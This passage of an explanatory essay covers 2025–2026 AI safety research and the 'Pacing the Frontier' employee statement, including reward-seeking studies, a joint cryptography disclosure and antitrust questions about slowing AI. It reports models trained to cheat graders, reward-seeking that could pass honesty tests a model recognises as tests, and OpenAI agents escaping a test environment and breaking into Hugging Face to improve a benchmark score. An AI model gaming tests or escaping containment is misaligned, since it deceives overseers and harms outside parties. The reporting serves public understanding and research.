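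The method also gave sensible results on models whose habits the researchers knew. The accompanying blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), describes two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. In a test of programming style, one had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The gap changed much less for the other model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

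The saved versions of o3 had no safety training, so these results don't show how often the released o3 would break a promise. The trend also may not hold for every model. In December 2026, vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This may be because Olmo 3 had less of this training than o3, but nobody has shown that.

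If reward-seeking does grow with training, exercises like the one in 2025 will become less informative. A model that keeps a promise because it thinks the grader rewards honesty will score well on any company's honesty test. Having a rival run the test helps only if the model doesn't realise it's a test.

### Why some traits spread in training

On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij, three colleagues at Apollo Research, and one researcher each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a second paper, on what makes traits like reward-seeking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers had mostly argued about these pressures in words, and measuring them would let researchers test who was right.

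One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work on every kind of task. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts during training, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 chances if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards could help on all 10,000 attempts either way, so its advantage over narrow tricks grows as training becomes more varied. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model.

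This is awkward for developers because varied training is also a good way to make a model generally capable. Adding more kinds of task won't by itself avoid the problem and, if the prediction is right, could make it worse.

In an unusually precise note on authorship, the paper attributes the research agenda and the broader judgments about AI risk to the Apollo authors alone. The researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood could therefore put their names to the mathematics and experiments without endorsing Apollo's view of what the field should do next. The monitorability paper made no such division among its 41 authors, though they probably disagreed on more points.

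### A joint warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same statement on their websites. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

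This was a coordinated disclosure, in which the people who find a flaw tell those who can help fix it before telling anyone else, and withhold details that attackers could use. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to reveal and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. Either company could have made the other's caution useless by publishing alone, so both had good reason to cooperate.

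The statement is a company commitment, unlike most of the documents that researchers have signed in a personal capacity. Both companies promised to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Outsiders will be able to check part of this, because anyone who connects to a public server can see what encryption it offers. They can't check the discoveries, which are justifiably secret.

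The companies also used the statement to defend their research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That may well be true of cryptography, but it is also a convenient argument for companies facing calls to slow down.

### Whether earlier statements led to this work

The most relevant specific request came in 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues asked developers to give outsiders access to their models. An outsider can check whether a company has done this, although the request didn't say how much access was enough. METR's inspection clearly met the request, while the 2025 exercise met it only if a rival counts as an outsider.

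The access did follow the 2023 paper, but METR's predecessor had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before it came out, and METR would probably have asked for more access anyway. The monitorability paper came out on 15 July 2025, too late to have caused that year's exercise, since Anthropic and OpenAI ran their tests in June and July. The Singapore Consensus, which encouraged rivals to share safety research, came out in May, leaving little time for it to prompt the exercise.

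OpenAI cited the monitorability paper in its report on the exercise to explain why it was showing readers the models' reasoning. The paper therefore influenced how OpenAI presented its results, though it didn't lead OpenAI to run the tests. OpenAI gave accountability and the chance to find gaps in its own testing as reasons for the exercise. The cryptography statement refers to the US government's warnings and standards, which are much more likely to have influenced it than any researchers' statement.

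Personal connections explain more of this work than citations do. Bowen Baker, a senior author on the monitorability paper, gave feedback on the reward-seeking post. Samuel Bowman, who endorsed the monitorability paper, co-wrote the 2026 study of misbehaving agents. Joint statements may have helped such researchers meet and trust one another, but they could also have met through their ordinary research. There would be stronger evidence of the statements' influence if a developer with few ties to this group, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, opened its internal models to an inspector and cited one of the statements as its reason.

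## The 2026 employee statement on pacing AI development

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of competing AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build ways of slowing AI development in case the world needs them. Three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the monitorability paper's two lead authors signed it. By September, several company heads were calling for an actual slowdown, but antitrust law may prevent competitors from arranging one among themselves.

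A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody had directed the agents to do this. They were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

### The request and its wording

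The signatories mainly worry that AI systems may soon do much of the research needed to build their successors, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. For example, if a thorough set of safety tests takes three months and research runs four times as fast as it does now, models will improve as much during testing as they now do in a year.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international project to build the technical and political tools for deciding how fast "the frontier of automated AI development" should move. They didn't describe the tools. One would presumably be a way to verify how much computing power each company uses for training, because no company will want to slow down if its rivals can secretly carry on. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, signed but commented that people would need "much more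 clarity" about what pacing means.

The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down now, say how dangerous AI would have to become before companies should, or mention extinction. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, gave the best argument for such a limited request. She called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and possibly unnecessary, but thought nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis.

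Zvi admired the wording and thought the drafters could hardly have been more explicit without losing signatories. Writing "pace" helped, since "pause" had come to mean a more drastic demand. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused them of "softpedaling". He suspected that ordinary readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Zvi agreed that "emerging risks" was ambiguous and thought it should be.

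Soares is right that the government can learn little from the phrase about what the signatories fear. But the ambiguity does less harm here than in the 2023 extinction statement, because this statement makes a request and the earlier one did not. Someone worried about cyberattacks would want many of the same tools as someone worried about extinction.

### Organisers, verification and anonymity

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One of Guidelight's leaders is Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who later criticised the reported design of GPT-6 Astra. The day after publication, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language, Axios reported. It isn't clear which words OpenAI influenced, but the statement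 was less independent of the companies than readers might assume from a list of employees.

Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, a hostile article for the student-run *Stanford Review*, describes the statement as part of a planned campaign by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its evidence is mostly personal connections and funding. Page Hedley, Guidelight's other leader, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX. Readers should know about these connections, but they don't show that anyone misled the signatories or told them what to think. Wang also presents the statement as a call for the government to slow AI down, which is a stronger request than the one the signatories made.

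People could sign anonymously, and the organisers then published only their employer's name. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) called the signatories "verified" but didn't explain how anyone had checked where they worked. The organisers knew who was behind at least one pseudonym. An OpenAI employee known online as roon gave them a real name, but they printed the pseudonym because it was "cooler". Outsiders can't check an entry that gives only "Anonymous" and "Google", so they have to trust the organisers.

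### Who signed

The table is based on a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list that a reader archived on the day of publication. The last column comes from Andrew Trask, whom Zvi quotes. Trask used slightly later signature counts and took employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | Signed anonymously | Share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | About a quarter | 9.8% |
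| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Under a fifth | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | Over a third | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | About a fifth | Not calculated |
| Others | 18 | 2% | A few | Not calculated |

Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. Its employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. The real gap with Google DeepMind is probably wider, because some Google signatories worked elsewhere in the company, for example in cloud computing.

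Anthropic's staff also risked the least by signing, since their chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four other co-founders signed and the company announced its support. Some may have felt expected to sign. In the earlier two-developer example, a rival that already expects Anthropic to favour caution learns little from another 500 Anthropic names, so its estimate p hardly changes. It learns more from the signature of Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. On the same day, Zhao's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

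Altman and Demis Hassabis, who both signed the 2023 extinction statement, weren't on the list, although OpenAI endorsed the request as a company. No one on the list named a Chinese developer as their employer, which is a serious gap for people who want an international effort.

Of the signatories, 267 (24%) withheld their names. Google's staff signed anonymously most often, perhaps because OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly endorsed the statement and Google had not. An anonymous signature does less to create common knowledge, because colleagues can't tell who agrees with them, but it may be more sincere, since the signer gets no credit for it.

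The signatories include the chief scientists, but also recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, who probably know no more than an informed outsider about how fast automated research is advancing. Trask's figures imply that about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening. The rest didn't necessarily disagree. More people signed over the following days, and by 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about the statement, it had 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever.

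### What the signatories wanted

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment. Commenters may hold stronger views than other signatories, so the comments are a poor guide to how common each view was, but they show how much people who signed the same statement could disagree.

Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet and wanted only the option to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI believed humanity had to slow the race to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted to keep up the pace of research but move more of it into safety.

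The signatories also disagreed about the role of government. John Schulman hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the US government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, arguing that the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" and was wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands.

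On China, Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google thought that China had shown a desire to cooperate on safety and that Americans should take up the offer.

These differences will matter once someone has to design the tools. Moore's conditions would require an agreement that China verifiably keeps, whereas a company could do what Atwood wants by changing its own budget. The signatories could agree in July because they had put off choosing between such approaches. Even Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought pacing might do more harm than good, could sign, because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

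The disagreement is less damaging than the one Struckman and Kupiec found among signatories of the 2023 pause letter, many of whom didn't support a pause. Almost everyone who commented in 2026 supported what they had asked for but disagreed about what should come next.

### The response in Washington

Before the statement came out, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and US officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. Altman said on 29 July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

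In early August the press reported a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the plan might slow development in practice, but noted that no formal agreement to slow down existed as of 19 August. The employee statement's signatories had requested an international effort, but the September accord between President Trump and six companies was domestic.

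Such an effort would go against the administration's stated view that international governance of AI would hobble the United States against China. The Next Web, which reported this view, thought it might be softening. China was also suspicious, and by mid-September it was calling the idea of pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

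Members of Congress were more receptive. Josh Gottheimer supported the petition by name and called for mandatory rules in a statement published on 4 August (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). He also gave the recent escapes of AI models as a reason. Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, linked the petition to his bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems. But Wang notes that Lieu had introduced the bill on 23 July, five days before the petition came out and two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Lieu's press release confirms that the incident prompted the bill.

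### The September calls for a slowdown

In September, company heads went further than the signatories had in July. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to slow their release of increasingly powerful tools. In July he had asked only for the means to slow down. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of other large developers joined his call.

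In those six weeks, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra (3 September), and by 4 September the sponsors of three state AI laws had called on developers to pace themselves. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who had signed the July statement, had left the company. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) also lists Anthropic's report on misuse of its models, including an attempt to build ballistic missiles, and news of another cyberattack by OpenAI agents.

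TechRadar connected the company heads' calls to the resignation. Any of these events explains the timing better than the July statement does. If the statement had been the main cause, the calls would probably have come in early August. The statement also didn't cause OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training that month. Altman had already said that the Hugging Face breach, the first he had felt "viscerally", forced the company to pause.

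The statement may still have made the September calls easier. Amodei could be confident that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta wanted the ability to slow down, because they had signed the same statement he had. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, had predicted this in his comment on the statement, saying that coordination becomes possible once people in different companies and countries can see that the others also want to slow down.

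The companies were also working together in private. In September, Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been collaborating on safety for several weeks. By his account, the collaboration began after the incident and probably after the statement, but the timing doesn't show which of the two led to it. Researchers at the three companies had worked together before either one.

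### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

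The safety group in that headline has a point, because a company that never finds outside testing appropriate can skip it and still keep its promise. The shared alerts are more useful, because a developer that hears about a rival's escaped agents can check its own systems for the same fault. But neither promise gives anyone a way to slow AI development. The most important party missing was the US government, which the July signatories had asked to support an international effort.

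### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Developers that agree with each other to delay their models might break antitrust law, although each can legally decide to delay its own. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hold back better products resembles an agreement to restrict supply, because customers have to wait and the companies no longer need to worry that a rival will get ahead.

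Good intentions are a weak defence for agreements that restrict competition. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition might lead engineers to do work that endangered the public. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and judges could not make an exception on the grounds that a product might be unsafe. AI researchers make a similar argument when they warn that competition leads developers to neglect safety.

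Competitors have much more freedom to ask the government for a rule than to agree on one among themselves. American courts generally protect joint petitions, even when the rule would help the petitioners. If Congress ordered every developer to slow down, no private agreement would be necessary. This is a good reason to address a statement to the federal government. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, state lawmakers instead wanted the developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" scheme among themselves, which is legally riskier.

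Some signatories had anticipated the problem. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI expected a slowdown to raise "a host" of such issues.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers claimed the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The subscribers will probably find this hard to prove from public remarks alone. Executives who call for the same policy may share a view without having made a deal, and some of the time they were asking for government action. Private messages about release dates would be much stronger evidence.

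According to the same report, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of work. Developers can usually tell one another about security flaws or testing methods without reducing competition, but an agreement not to train larger models before the spring does reduce it, so a careful lawyer would want a waiver or a law first.

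For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies that want to share test methods or warnings. It would reassure companies less about an agreement to slow down, because customers could still sue over it, as the chatbot subscribers did.

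### The charge of commercial self-interest

Leading companies can gain from regulation if it costs their smaller rivals more. If the tests and paperwork for a licence cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The Next Web noted that critics accuse the big developers of seeking this advantage with every safety letter, and called the accusation "a charge, not a proven motive".

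There is some evidence for it. OpenAI helped write a request to its own government. According to Wang, Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a political group that funds a campaign committee. Wang also found Anthropic at or near the top of the lists of donors to Lieu and to Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of another AI bill. Such lists normally include employees' donations, so they don't show a corporate strategy by themselves. Willison reports that, in the same week as the statement, Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and stopping it would protect Anthropic's business as well as any secrets that matter for security.

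However, slowing frontier development is an odd way to protect a lead. If the leading developers stop for six months while a rival nine months behind keeps working, the rival will be only three months behind when they resume. The leaders would gain only if the rule also held back the companies behind them. Whom a pacing rule would cover therefore deserves careful scrutiny, and the signatories left that open.

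The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky made a simpler objection, that the signatories' companies "could just stop". The signatories had already answered this in the statement, writing that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy liked the letter because it called on the government to do something that companies couldn't do alone. The signatories' answer is mostly convincing, but companies can stop alone for a short time. OpenAI did in August, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

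Several signatories shared the critics' worry. Krisciunas was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that if rules applied only to public models, the most advanced AI would move into private systems that only a select few could use. His point suggests that a fair test of the companies' motives is whether they support a rule that also covers the models they use internally. Such a rule would burden the leading companies and hardly affect a small rival, so a leader that supports it is probably not just protecting its market.

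### Influence on governments and companies

The signatories named the government that should act and the kind of project it should support, which is more than the extinction statement's signatories did. But they gave no budget or deadline, and a single speech in favour of such a project might count as "support".

The White House vetting plan, the September accord and the US absence from the Paris Call suggest that the administration preferred to deal with US companies. If it had taken up the employees' request, it would be negotiating with other countries over how to verify a slowdown, or at least paying for research on verification.

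Much of what followed the statement was already under way by 28 July. The signatories described their request as "building on work already underway" to monitor new models. Axios reported that Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause. Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test frontier models in July, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions a group of economists who asked for stronger regulation a few days before the statement. With several appeals in July alone, it is hard to credit any later decision to the employee statement.

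Gottheimer and Lieu cited the statement, but neither could commit the government to an international effort. The statement's wording spread more widely than its request. OpenAI wrote of "pacing" its models in August, and the state lawmakers and Amodei both used "pace the frontier" in September. The phrase may not have started with the statement, since Anthropic said its own June research had pointed to the need for tools to "deliberately pace" development.
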